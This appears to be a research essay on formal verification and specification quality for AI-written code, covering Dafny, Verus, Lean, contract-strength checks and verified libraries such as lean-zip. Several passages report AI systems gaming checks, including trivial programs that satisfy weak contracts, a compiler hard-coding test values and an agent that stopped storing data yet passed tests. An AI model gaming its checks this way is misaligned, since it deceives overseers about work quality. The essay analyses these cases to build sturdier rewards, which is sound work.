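The Verus result is the most informative about gaming. The model had trained only on Dafny, so a trick that relied on a flaw in Dafny would probably not have worked in Verus. But a habit of writing trivial programs for weak contracts could have carried over, and these tests check the programs only against their contracts.

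### From a proof to a repository patch

The final experiment does include a separate measure of what people wanted. The model received the issue report, the Nagini contract and access to the project's code from before the fix. It had to submit a verified Nagini program and a patch to the real code. The project's own tests, which the model never saw, graded the patch. Edits to test files didn't count.

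Both parts earned a reward. The patch's reward was the share of the issue's failing tests that now passed, minus the share of previously passing tests that now failed, plus 3 if the patch fixed every failing test and broke no passing ones.

The table shows how many of the 109 held-out issues ended with a verified program and how many with a patch that passed the tests.

| Run | Evaluation | Program verified | Patch passed |
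|---|---|---|---|
| With specialist | First | 83 (76.1%) | 65 (59.6%) |
| With specialist | Last | 95 (87.2%) | 79 (72.5%) |
| Without specialist | First | 92 (84.4%) | 68 (62.4%) |
| Without specialist | Last | 98 (89.9%) | 69 (63.3%) |

The paper's headline figures for the run with the specialist are 88.1% verified and 72.5% passed. Each is the highest of eight evaluations, and the two come from different points in training. At the last evaluation, at least 16 issues had a verified program but a failing patch, compared with at least 29 in the run without the specialist.

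With the specialist, the verification and patch success rates both rose by about 0.3 percentage points per training step, and neither trend is likely to be chance. The paper describes verification as still improving without the specialist, but that trend isn't statistically distinguishable from zero in the paper's own test (p = 0.15). Patch success without it climbed to 68.8% and then fell back, with no detectable overall trend (p = 0.67).

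It isn't obvious why the specialist would help with patches, since it writes only proof annotations. It may have left the model more turns to explore the repository. But there was only one run of each kind, the runs started from different checkpoints, and each evaluation has a standard error of about four points.

The better patches can't be attributed to the verifier either. Tests supplied the reward for the patch throughout, so the model might have improved just as much without proving anything. Ma and colleagues don't report a run with the patch reward alone, which would have settled this.

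One Django issue shows how a program can pass verification while the corresponding patch fails. When a developer renames a model but its database table keeps the same name, Django should leave the database alone. The Nagini version of this task is a function that receives two integers, representing the old and new table names, and a list of related tables. It must return an empty list if the integers are equal and a nonempty list if they aren't. A program that returns `[]` in the first case and `[1]` in the second meets this contract. Writing that program requires no knowledge of Django, but writing the patch requires finding the right method and stopping all the database operations at the right point.

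A patch can therefore fail for several reasons when the proof is valid:

- The model may not have carried the proved behaviour over into the repository. Nothing in the reward compares the program with the patch, and the two scores can even come from different submissions.
- The contract may leave out behaviour that the tests check.
- The patch may break code that the Nagini program doesn't model. A typical issue has 50 tests to guard against this.
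- The contract may rest on a wrong assumption about existing code. Where the fix calls functions that it doesn't change, the benchmark describes them with axioms, which its builders tested but did not prove.

Ma and colleagues don't say how many failures had each cause. Ma, Mikek and colleagues claim that a verified program guarantees a successful fix only if the patch is equivalent to the program.

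Their experiments suggest that a stronger model can meet that condition. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of all 500 issues unaided, 88.2% when told which functions and files to change, and 96.2% when given the Nagini contract. The success rate was still 95.0% when they also required a verified program and confirmation from three model judges that the program matched the patch. Much of the 35B model's gap may therefore come from its difficulty writing patches rather than from faults in the contracts.

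The tests are also an imperfect measure of intent. For a typical issue, only one test checks whether the problem is fixed. Opus wrote 425 patches unaided that passed every test, and model auditors found that 134 of them behaved differently from the official fix on some input. Some of those differences may involve behaviour the issue left open, but others are probably mistakes. The 79 passing patches from the 35B model may contain similar mistakes.

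## What passes for verified code in audits

Studies of verified code usually report the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this figure conflates three questions:

- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proof refer to the stated specification?
- Does the specification capture what the user asked for?

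Their example is a routine that returns the largest element of a list. Suppose a specification file defines the right answer as follows:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int)
{
  m in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
}
```

A predicate is a named condition, and it constrains a program only if the program's contract uses it. A model might write a loop that correctly tracks the largest element so far but leave out the loop invariant. If the contract uses the predicate `MaxCorrect`, Dafny rejects the program even though the code is correct, because it can't prove the contract without the invariant.

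The next program gets past the verifier but fails on the second question:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The contract has no postcondition, so Dafny has nothing to prove about the result. `MaxCorrect` is still in the specification file, but nothing refers to it.

A program can fail only on the third question if it includes `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)` but defines `MaxCorrect` as just `m >= 0`. The same body then verifies, even though it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. This is the contract from Tan's cowbell task, but with a name that suggests correctness. It is also too strong for some inputs. For example, it forbids the correct answer for [−5, −3], which is −3.

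Vempaty and colleagues automated a check for the second question. This syntactic check takes less than 10 milliseconds per component and accepts a contract if at least one postcondition names a predicate or function from the specification file. They wrote it after auditing their own system and finding that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted did not meet this condition.

### A 99% success rate with few postconditions

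Vempaty and colleagues then applied the check to a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a language model writes a Dafny program and a compiler translates it into Python. They rebuilt the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten programs for each problem in three collections of programming tasks.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
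| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Of those accepted, any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Of those accepted, a postcondition that names a defined specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Of those accepted and tested, failed the tests | 6.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

The last row follows from the paper's counts of programs that passed.

The cause is probably the prompt. Its worked example shows a method with no postcondition, followed by a main routine full of test cases written as `expect` statements. Dafny checks an `expect` statement when the program runs, but assumes it is true during verification. For most of these programs, acceptance therefore shows that they terminate and avoid errors such as indexing past the end of an array, but not that they return the right answer. Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric rather than the pipeline, since the model followed the published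 example.

Most of the HumanEval programs worked, but the proofs contributed little to that. On HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same problems, 1,270 programs passed, so at least 355 of the 1,625 verified programs (22%) failed.

Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than programs without one, by 14.0 percentage points on HumanEval and by 6.5 and 9.4 points on the other two collections. The comparison doesn't control for difficulty, and the model may have written postconditions more often for harder problems, so the gap doesn't show that writing a contract harms the code.

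The 1.9% figure also needs care, because the syntactic check rejects a good postcondition if the model writes it out in full instead of naming a predicate. For example, a contract with `ensures m in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m` would fail. The check also accepts a contract that names a predicate defined as `true`. The 5.3% figure is safer, because a program with no postcondition can't have a meaningful one.

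Vempaty and colleagues prompted the model and never trained it on the verdict, so it gained nothing by leaving postconditions out, and this was not gaming in the sense of Tan's experiment. But the result does show that the verdict would make a poor reward. With an acceptance rate of 99.1%, at least 93% of groups of eight programs would contain no failure and so give GRPO no training signal. The remaining groups would mostly teach the model to avoid whatever Dafny still rejects, which has little to do with solving the problem.

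### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

In Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, VCG, separate agents plan the program and write the specification, the code and the proof. The pipeline counts a component as verified only if its contract names something from the specification file. All 18,008 components it delivered as verified in the study passed the syntactic check.

The tests used two sets of Rust programs, one from a Rust version of MBPP and the other from the LeetCode problems in *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for verified Rust code. Dafny had verified every component of the programs counted here from both sets.

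| | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP in Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

The obvious explanation is a specification that misses part of the request, since an agent wrote each specification from the problem description. But the tests ran on Rust code translated from Dafny, so a fault in the translation or in the code connecting the program to the tests could produce the same result. The tests themselves could also be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues list these possibilities but don't estimate how much each contributed.

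Hidden tests also check only the program the model wrote. A model may write a correct program under a contract that would also have allowed a wrong one, and that program would pass the tests. Anyone who wants to reuse the contract as a training target has to evaluate the contract itself.

### Comparing a contract with a reference

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides 189 tasks in Lean, each with an English description, working code, a reference contract and tests. At least two authors reviewed each task. In one task, the routine must remove the element at position k of an array. Its postcondition has three clauses: the result is one element shorter, the elements before position k are unchanged, and the later elements have moved one place to the left.

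For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, counting from zero, the right result is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The benchmark also supplies wrong results, and each of these breaks a different clause:

| Wrong result | Clause that rejects it |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | Length |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | Elements before position k |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | Elements after position k |

If a model's contract leaves out the third clause, it accepts [1, 2, 4, 4]. *VERINA* combines such tests with attempts to prove how the contract relates to the reference, to check whether it rejects wrong results and accepts all correct ones. OpenAI's o3, the best of the general models tested in 2025, wrote a contract that did both for 52.3% of tasks.

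The comparison is reliable only if the reference is correct, and a person had to write and check that reference. The test sets are also small, with a median of 12 negative tests per task, and some of those test the precondition rather than the postcondition. These limits matter because proofs in Lean are hard to find automatically. In the same study, o3 found a proof for only 4.9% of tasks when given working code and its contract.

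Ye and colleagues anticipated the leakage that Tan found in the farm task and wrote the reference contracts so that a model can't turn one directly into a program.

### Proving that only one output is possible

Zeng and colleagues' VeriEquivBench needs no reference contract. Its check asks Dafny to prove that the contract leaves only one possible output for each input. For a precondition P and a postcondition Q, that means

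P(x) ∧ Q(x, y₁) ∧ Q(x, y₂) ⟹ y₁ = y₂.

The contract `m >= 0` fails because, for the list [5, 3, 7], both 0 and 7 satisfy it. `MaxCorrect` as first defined passes, because a nonempty list has only one largest value. The proof covers every allowed input, which no set of tests can do.

A failed proof may mean that the contract is weak or that Dafny missed the proof, as Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) explain in *DafnyCert*. In one example, a routine squares every element of an array, and the contract fixes the whole result, but the VeriEquivBench check still fails. The check represents the second result as an arbitrary array. Dafny can't establish that this array existed before the routine ran, so it discards the contract's conditions on the array's contents.

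Silva and colleagues look for direct evidence that a contract is weak. Their tool makes small changes to the program, or replaces its whole body with default values, and keeps any altered version that still meets the contract. It then searches for an input on which the original and altered programs give different results. The altered program and that input prove that the contract allows more than one output, which anyone can confirm by running Dafny.

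VeriEquivBench labels the contract for a routine called `AddMinimumRungs` as strong. Given the heights of a ladder's rungs, the routine should return the smallest number of extra rungs needed to keep every step within a given distance. For a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the correct answer is 462. The postcondition only requires a nonnegative result, so a program that returns 0 verifies.

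In VeriEquivBench's single-method files, 70.2% of the contracts labelled strong turned out to be weak. The benchmark's builders had asked a language model to write one strong and one weak contract for each problem, and labelled each contract according to what they had requested. Human labels were more reliable. In a second dataset of 218 methods, Silva and colleagues disagreed with the human annotators on 20, and in 19 of these the annotators had called a weak contract strong.

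Weakness in this sense isn't always a fault, as in the example of the two customers called Smith. A contract can also allow exactly one output and still describe the wrong one, as y = x does for the faulty absolute-value routine.

Experts also leave gaps in specifications. Silva and colleagues describe one in IronFleet, a distributed system that researchers verified in Dafny. Its code recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once, but its specification didn't require this. A separate team disabled that protection with a small patch, and the system still verified.

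### Running the contract on wrong answers

Xie and colleagues' tool Post2Exe translates a postcondition into an ordinary program that checks whether a given input and output satisfy it. The tool then runs this program on outputs known to be wrong. SpecRL turned this idea into a training reward.

The wrong outputs come from plausible but faulty solutions written by a language model, small errors that an automatic tool introduces into the code, and direct changes to correct outputs. A typical problem has about 2,600 of them, compared with 12 in *VERINA*.

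This exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest that human experts had already reviewed for completeness. In one problem, a routine must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions. Xie and colleagues repaired it by requiring each position to be −1 or nonnegative.

Post2Exe can translate about 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and it found a fault in roughly 7% of those it could run. The postconditions it can't translate, such as those that range over infinitely many values, need human review. Even testing with thousands of wrong outputs can miss a gap that appears only for unusual inputs. A routine that answers yes or no has only one wrong output to try for each input.

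The method also relies on knowing which outputs are wrong, which is difficult when a problem has several right answers. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that the benchmark's repository contains 61 extra problems that each need their own judge to check outputs. These problems have no test suites, and Xie and colleagues left them out of their main evaluation.

Vempaty and colleagues used Post2Exe to examine VCG's contracts for the 1,316 LeetCode programs that had both verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's full evaluation, which tests the postcondition and checks that the precondition is equivalent to the reference. Some of the other 781 may have had an unsuitable precondition or a postcondition that was too strong, so 781 isn't a count of weak contracts. But the result suggests that hidden tests greatly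 understate how often working code has a bad contract.

### Bugs that a specification catches and tests miss

The case for specifications rests on the opposite error, in which a program passes its tests but breaks a condition that someone could have stated formally. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, found six such cases in SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects. For each case, they wrote a short Lean specification based on the bug report, and simplified Lean versions of the code before and after the official fix. The faulty code had passed the projects' tests, but its Lean version failed the specification, while the Lean version of the fixed code met it.

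One bug was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A derangement of a list is a rearrangement that leaves no element in its original position. SymPy's function for generating derangements was supposed to discard any candidate that matched the input in some position, but it compared candidates with a sorted copy of the input. This made no difference when the input was sorted, but for the input [1, 0], the function accepted [1, 0] itself, because it differs from the sorted list [0, 1] in both positions.

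The specification requires any candidate the function accepts to differ from the input in every position. This applies to all lists, including unsorted ones, even if nobody thinks to test them.

A formula in the paper shows why rare errors escape tests. If a bug affects a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that k independent random tests all miss it is

(1 − ε)ᵏ.

A bug that affects one input in ten thousand has about a 90% chance of going undetected in 1,000 random tests. Programmers do better when they choose tests that target likely mistakes, but only for mistakes they can foresee.

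The six cases don't show that specifications would have caught these bugs in advance. The researchers wrote each specification after the bug was known, while the project's tests were written before anyone knew of it. With the same hindsight, a single test on [1, 0] would have caught the SymPy bug. The researchers also chose the six from about twenty attempts, leaving out some whose simplified Lean code didn't reflect the rest of the project well.

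As training targets, most of these specifications would be easy to game. A derangement filter that rejects every candidate meets its specification, which Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, since they wanted to capture only the condition that the bug violated. Three others have the same weakness:

- SymPy's equation classifier must not give a certain label to the wrong kind of equation, so it could refuse to give the label at all.
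- A scikit-learn routine must return its coefficients as a vector, but any vector will do.
- An Astropy routine must combine two data masks without an error, but the specification doesn't say what the combined mask should contain.

A larger experiment in the same paper gives little evidence that tests miss many errors in small programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote solutions to the tasks in *VERINA* and another Lean benchmark, and 382 solutions passed the tests. Each model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each of its solutions correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove it wrong. The models proved 66 solutions correct and none wrong. They reached no verdict on the other 316, but Amrollahi and colleagues think most of those are probably correct.

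Larger projects create more opportunities for tests and proofs to disagree, and either can fail when the other succeeds. In Ma and colleagues' patch tasks, the projects' tests rejected patches even when the model had verified a program for the same issue.

### Proofs that 123 libraries don't crash

In the largest recent verification project, researchers avoided writing specifications for individual programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz harnesses, which are small programs that pass arbitrary data to a library so an automatic tool can search for inputs that crash it. The researchers turned each harness into a theorem stating that no input crashes it.

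Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), who criticise the method, describe it most fully in *Pre-QED*. The pipeline compiles the library and harness into a single program for RISC-V processors, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes. It combines this program with a formal model of the processor and of Linux processes, and generates the theorem automatically. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant that, like Lean, checks proofs with a small kernel.

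Across 239 harnesses, the proofs establish that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory-safety violation or a failed assertion. This holds for every memory layout and operating system response that the model allows. The proofs are about machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) on the Russian news site OpenNET.

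The work also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. OpenNET gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Lim and colleagues add that some bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try.

When Claude finds a bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. This can be gamed, because the easiest program to prove free of crashes is one that does nothing. The pipeline therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for auditing. A contract comparison like Ma and colleagues' wouldn't help here, because patching changes the program without changing the theorem.

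The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers inputs below 64 MB, although the researchers can raise this bound and repeat the proof.
- It covers single-threaded RISC-V programs that include all their libraries, whereas most computers run versions compiled for other processors.
- It depends on the accuracy of the processor and operating-system models, and on the soundness of the proof checker.
- It says nothing about whether the output is right, unless the harness itself checks this.

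Some harnesses do check the output. One might compress data, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original. A proof that the assertion never fails then also shows that decompression recovers the original data. OpenNET also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for its data format, which is a much stronger specification than the absence of crashes.

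Lim and colleagues mainly object that a harness uses a library in only one way. They illustrate this with a small invented library for reading data in pieces. Its read function should never copy more than the remaining data, but it limits the copy to the total size. If a caller reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, the second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness opens the source, reads once and closes it. A proof that the harness never crashes is correct, but a program that reads twice can still trigger the bug.

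Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that interpret their input as a sequence of calls and allow any sequence that follows the library's rules. A proof would then cover every program that uses the library properly. AI agents infer the rules from the code and documentation, and the researchers check the resulting harnesses by hand. If the agents wrongly infer that reading twice is forbidden, the new harness will miss the same bug, just as an overly strong precondition would. The researchers have published harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges, because proving them requires reasoning about call sequences of any length.

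## Turning plain-language requests into contracts

Lim and colleagues' agents had to work out a library's rules from its documentation. Most requests for software also begin in plain language, so a person or a model has to translate them into a contract before a verifier can check the code. The verifier can't check the translation, because the request isn't a formal statement.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that this translation is now the main challenge in making AI-written software reliable. He gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Each reading has a short, complete contract. If the translator picks the wrong one, a model can earn the full reward for a program the user didn't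 want, without gaming the contract.

Lahiri describes four ways to write down what the user meant, from the least to the most complete:

- tests, which give the expected output for particular inputs;
- code contracts, which the program checks as it runs;
- logical contracts in languages such as Dafny and Verus, which a verifier has to prove;
- domain-specific languages, in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it.

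At the most formal end of the range, a system called 3DGen translated the prose standards for 20 network formats into a specialised language, and a verified compiler then produced the parsing code. Few projects need that much formality, and Lahiri recommends starting with a few tests where the request is ambiguous and adding stronger specifications where reliability matters more.

### Asking the user about disputed cases

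Only the user knows what the request meant, but users have little time and many can't read formal logic. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, shows them examples instead. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder looks for inputs for which the programs give different outputs. It shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output and asks whether that output is correct. The user answers yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

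Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some candidate programs return [2, 2] and others return [2]. If the user rejects [2, 2], the contract needs a clause that forbids repeats.

In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, and they reported less mental effort. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. It also measured how well people judged programs, not contracts, although the approved examples can be used to test a contract too. A more basic limit is that TiCoder asks the user only about cases where the candidate programs disagree. If every candidate keeps one copy of each duplicate, TiCoder won't ask about duplicates, even if the user wanted every copy removed.

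### Scoring a contract with correct and altered outputs

Lahiri had already shown how to test a contract with such examples in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*. The method needs tests but no program. It first uses Dafny to prove that the contract accepts the correct output of every test. It then alters each output up to five times and measures completeness as the share of altered outputs that the contract rejects.

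GPT-4 had written a contract for the shared-elements task, and human reviewers had labelled it strong. With the variables renamed, it reads:

```
ensures forall e :: e in res ==> InArray(a, e) && InArray(b, e)
ensures forall m, n :: 0 <= m < n < |res| ==> res[m] != res[n]
```

The first clause says that everything in the result is in both arrays, but not that everything in both arrays is in the result. Changing `==>` to `<==>` adds the missing half. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the two versions compare as follows:

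| Output | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [5] | accepts | rejects |
| [6] | rejects | rejects |
| [] | accepts | rejects |

Lahiri's tool gave the original contract a completeness score of 0.6. It found the gap by trying [4] and [5], but it could not try the empty list because it alters a list by dropping or inserting a single element. The empty list matters more in training, because a model could return it for every pair of arrays and satisfy this contract. Anyone who uses the method to choose training targets should therefore also test trivial outputs, such as an empty list, zero or the input itself.

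The tool worked on 64 of the dataset's 153 contracts. With a few exceptions, contracts that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. One weak contract required only that a count be nonnegative, as in Tan's cowbell task. The tool also found that three contracts labelled strong were incomplete. It couldn't handle some of the remaining contracts because Dafny struggles to evaluate recursive definitions and "there exists" conditions on particular values.

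Because the expected outputs come from whoever set the task, this method can catch a contract that accurately describes buggy code. For the faulty absolute-value routine, a test with input −3 and expected output 3 rejects the contract y = x, which would get the maximum score under Huang and colleagues' reward. The tests also exposed a contract for removing duplicates in which GPT-4 had chosen the wrong interpretation of the request. But tests can be wrong too. One task in the dataset gave the cube of 5 as 25, so a correct contract failed.

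### Models that write a contract before the code

Better contracts should also help a model that reads them before writing code. In *Better Specifications, Better Code*, Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models to write contracts. The unmodified version of each model then wrote the program from the original task and the contract.

The tasks came from TACO, a collection of programming-contest problems with tests. GPT-4o-mini wrote a contract for each of 3,714 problems and then a program based on it. The researchers kept a contract for review if its program passed at least one test. That is a very low bar, but two of the researchers then checked each remaining contract against its problem. This left 2,165 examples, of which 2,056 were for training.

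Each contract is a JSON object containing the interface, preconditions, postconditions and invariants. Every clause has a formal expression and a description in English. Comparing the two reveals some errors. In one task, the program had to combine a quantity over all contiguous stretches of a list. The untuned model's contract described this correctly in English, but its formal expression computed the quantity only once. The program that followed was wrong, although the model had also failed this task without a contract.

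Before using a contract, the fine-tuned model reviews it for clauses that are wrong, vague or missing, and for expressions that don't match their descriptions. The review uses only the problem's text, without running any code. The model can attempt up to five repairs, and it keeps the original contract if none passes a second review. The table shows how many of 1,007 held-out problems each model solved in one attempt, passing all tests.

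| Model | No contract | Contract from original model | Contract from fine-tuned model | After review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 |

Every step helped every model, but the whole procedure added only 15 to 33 solved problems out of 1,007. Some of that gain may come from making the model restate the problem rather than from the contract's logic. Preconditions don't specify what the output should be, yet Qwen3.5-27B solved 208 problems when it received only the preconditions, which accounts for 10 of its 15 extra solutions. Gidey and colleagues didn't test a careful restatement in ordinary English, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

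Repair also did harm. Across the five models, 112 failing programs passed after the review, but 73 passing ones then failed. Some repairs added a false constraint or removed useful information. The reviewing model was not much better than chance at finding bad contracts. For Qwen3.5-27B, it flagged 296 of the 481 contracts that people judged defective, but also 211 of the 526 they judged sound. In a separate assessment after repair, people judged only 426 contracts correct. The two assessments may have used different standards, but they provide no evidence that repair increased the number of correct contracts.

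The models solved between 25% and 36% of problems when given a correct contract, and between 9% and 17% when the contract contained a wrong clause. Problems that are hard to specify are probably also hard to program, so this gap overstates the damage bad contracts do. Comparing each group with the results for the same problems without a contract would have given a fairer estimate.

### Run-time contracts as a reward

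In that study, nothing checked whether the program obeyed its contract. A training environment could do this by running the program on sampled inputs and scoring the clauses that hold. If f is the program, x₁ to xₙ are inputs that satisfy the precondition, and Q₁ to Qₘ are the postcondition's clauses, the reward would be

R = (1 / nm) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Qⱼ(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where a clause counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Consider the sorting contract with its two clauses, "sorted" and "permutation", and the inputs [3, 1, 2], [5, 4], [1, 2, 3] and [7]:

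| Program | "Sorted" holds | "Permutation" holds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Insertion sort that skips the last element | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Returns the input unchanged | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Returns the empty list | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |

The contract is complete, yet a program that does nothing scores as high as one that nearly sorts. If the policy hasn't yet written a correct sort, GRPO could reinforce programs that just return the input. An all-or-nothing reward avoids this by giving all three wrong programs zero, but the policy learns nothing from a group without a correct program. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the equivalent rewards for unit tests. Rewarding the share of tests passed didn't consistently produce better models than requiring all of them to pass.

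Run-time checking covers fewer inputs than a proof but more than a fixed test suite. Because the contract can check any output, the environment can draw new inputs at every training step, so a policy can't memorize the answers.

The main advantage is that the model doesn't have to write proof annotations, which Ma and colleagues identify as the bottleneck in practice. The method also works in ordinary languages such as Python, but running programs still takes time. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared test-based rewards with one based on static checks, which examine the code without running it and take much less work than a proof. The static reward improved three of the four models and cut training time by up to half for some.

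Any gap in the contract affects both kinds of check, but run-time checking adds other gaps. Suppose a Python routine meant to sort a list instead empties it and returns it. If the environment compares the output with that same list, both are empty, so the output passes as a sorted permutation of the input. To prevent this, the environment has to keep a separate copy of the original list. A program could also interfere with the code that checks it, unless the two run in isolation.

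No published training run appears to use a reward of this kind, and the systems that Masud and colleagues reviewed generally rely on unit tests. Researchers, including Gidey and colleagues, have used contracts mainly to guide generation. The closest experiment, *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trained a 14-billion-parameter model using rewards from unit tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model. The gains were comparable to those from training with known correct answers. This suggests that model-written checks can work as a reward, but a contract has to be right for every input, while a wrong unit test affects only one.

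### What a round-trip theorem guarantees

Even a requirement that sounds complete can leave out the purpose of the program. A user who asks for a compression tool will certainly want decompression to return the original file. The following Lean program meets that requirement:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data

theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) :
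    decompress (compress data) = data := rfl
```

Both functions return their input unchanged, so `rfl` proves that the two sides are equal by definition. The program would also pass a run-time check on any file.

One way to repair the contract would be to require the compressed file to be no larger than the output of some simple reference compressor. Requiring it to be smaller than the original would be too strong, because no program can shorten every file. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so a compressor that shortened every n-bit file would turn two different files into the same one, and no decompressor could restore both.

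*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean with little human guidance. De Moura created Lean, and his colleague Kim Morrison ran the project, now called lean-zip. Claude first wrote a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem is the round-trip property: for any data under one gigabyte and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. The size limit came from how Claude built the proof. In a version that Lean (2026) presented in June, the caller chooses the maximum size.

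This guarantee is much stronger than any number of tests, because no file within the limit can come back damaged. But the pair of functions that copy their input would satisfy the same theorem, and so would a compressor and decompressor that used a format no other software could read. The tests taken from zlib tie lean-zip to the standard format. The theorem also doesn't cover speed, or files that lean-zip's own compressor didn't produce.

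De Moura argues that a capable enough system can overfit to any fixed set of tests. He says that a C compiler written by Claude, for example, hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. But "A proof cannot be gamed", he writes, because it covers all inputs. A proof does rule out this kind of hard-coding, but the copying functions come with a valid proof too. He also expects wrong assumptions to show up as statements that can't be proved. This works when a specification requires too much, but one that requires too little is easier to prove.

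His shortcut for writing specifications solves much of this problem. A slow program that is obviously correct serves as the specification, and the model has to write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result. For a decompressor, this fixes the output for every input, including damaged files, so a function that returns its input would fail. The model could still submit the slow program itself, which would pass the equivalence check, so a separate measure has to reward speed.

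Coding agents have since worked on lean-zip in roughly this way, changing the code to make it faster and having Lean recheck the proof each time. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that lean-zip now compresses a 212 MB collection of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust implementation, although other libraries are faster still. If the round-trip theorem and speed were the only checks, the best solution would be to copy the data without compressing it. Lorica also describes a real case of this kind, in which an agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing data and still passed its tests.

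The slow program has to be right as well. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal specification of Deflate, the format that zlib uses. He noted that nobody can verify the specification itself, so he tested it on a standard collection of files.

An attempt to break lean-zip shows the limits of its proofs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* removed the theorems, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and had Claude search for crashes. More than 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code. However, they found that a 156-byte archive could crash the program if it listed its contents as several exabytes, because the part that reads archives had no theorems. They also found a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which every proof about a Lean program assumes is correct. The absence of memory errors in the application code is due at least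 as much to Lean's design, which rules out most of them, as to the round-trip theorem.

Stronger theorems now take little effort to prove. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decoder for Zstandard, a compression format. Part of the decoder builds a table of states, and several language models could prove four properties of that table in about 20 minutes. One property is that for each symbol in use, exactly one state leads to any given next state. By comparison, the team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

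But the theorem about the table applies only when the function produces one, so a function that always reports failure satisfies all four properties. The author used the standard's three sample tables as ordinary tests, and that function fails every one.

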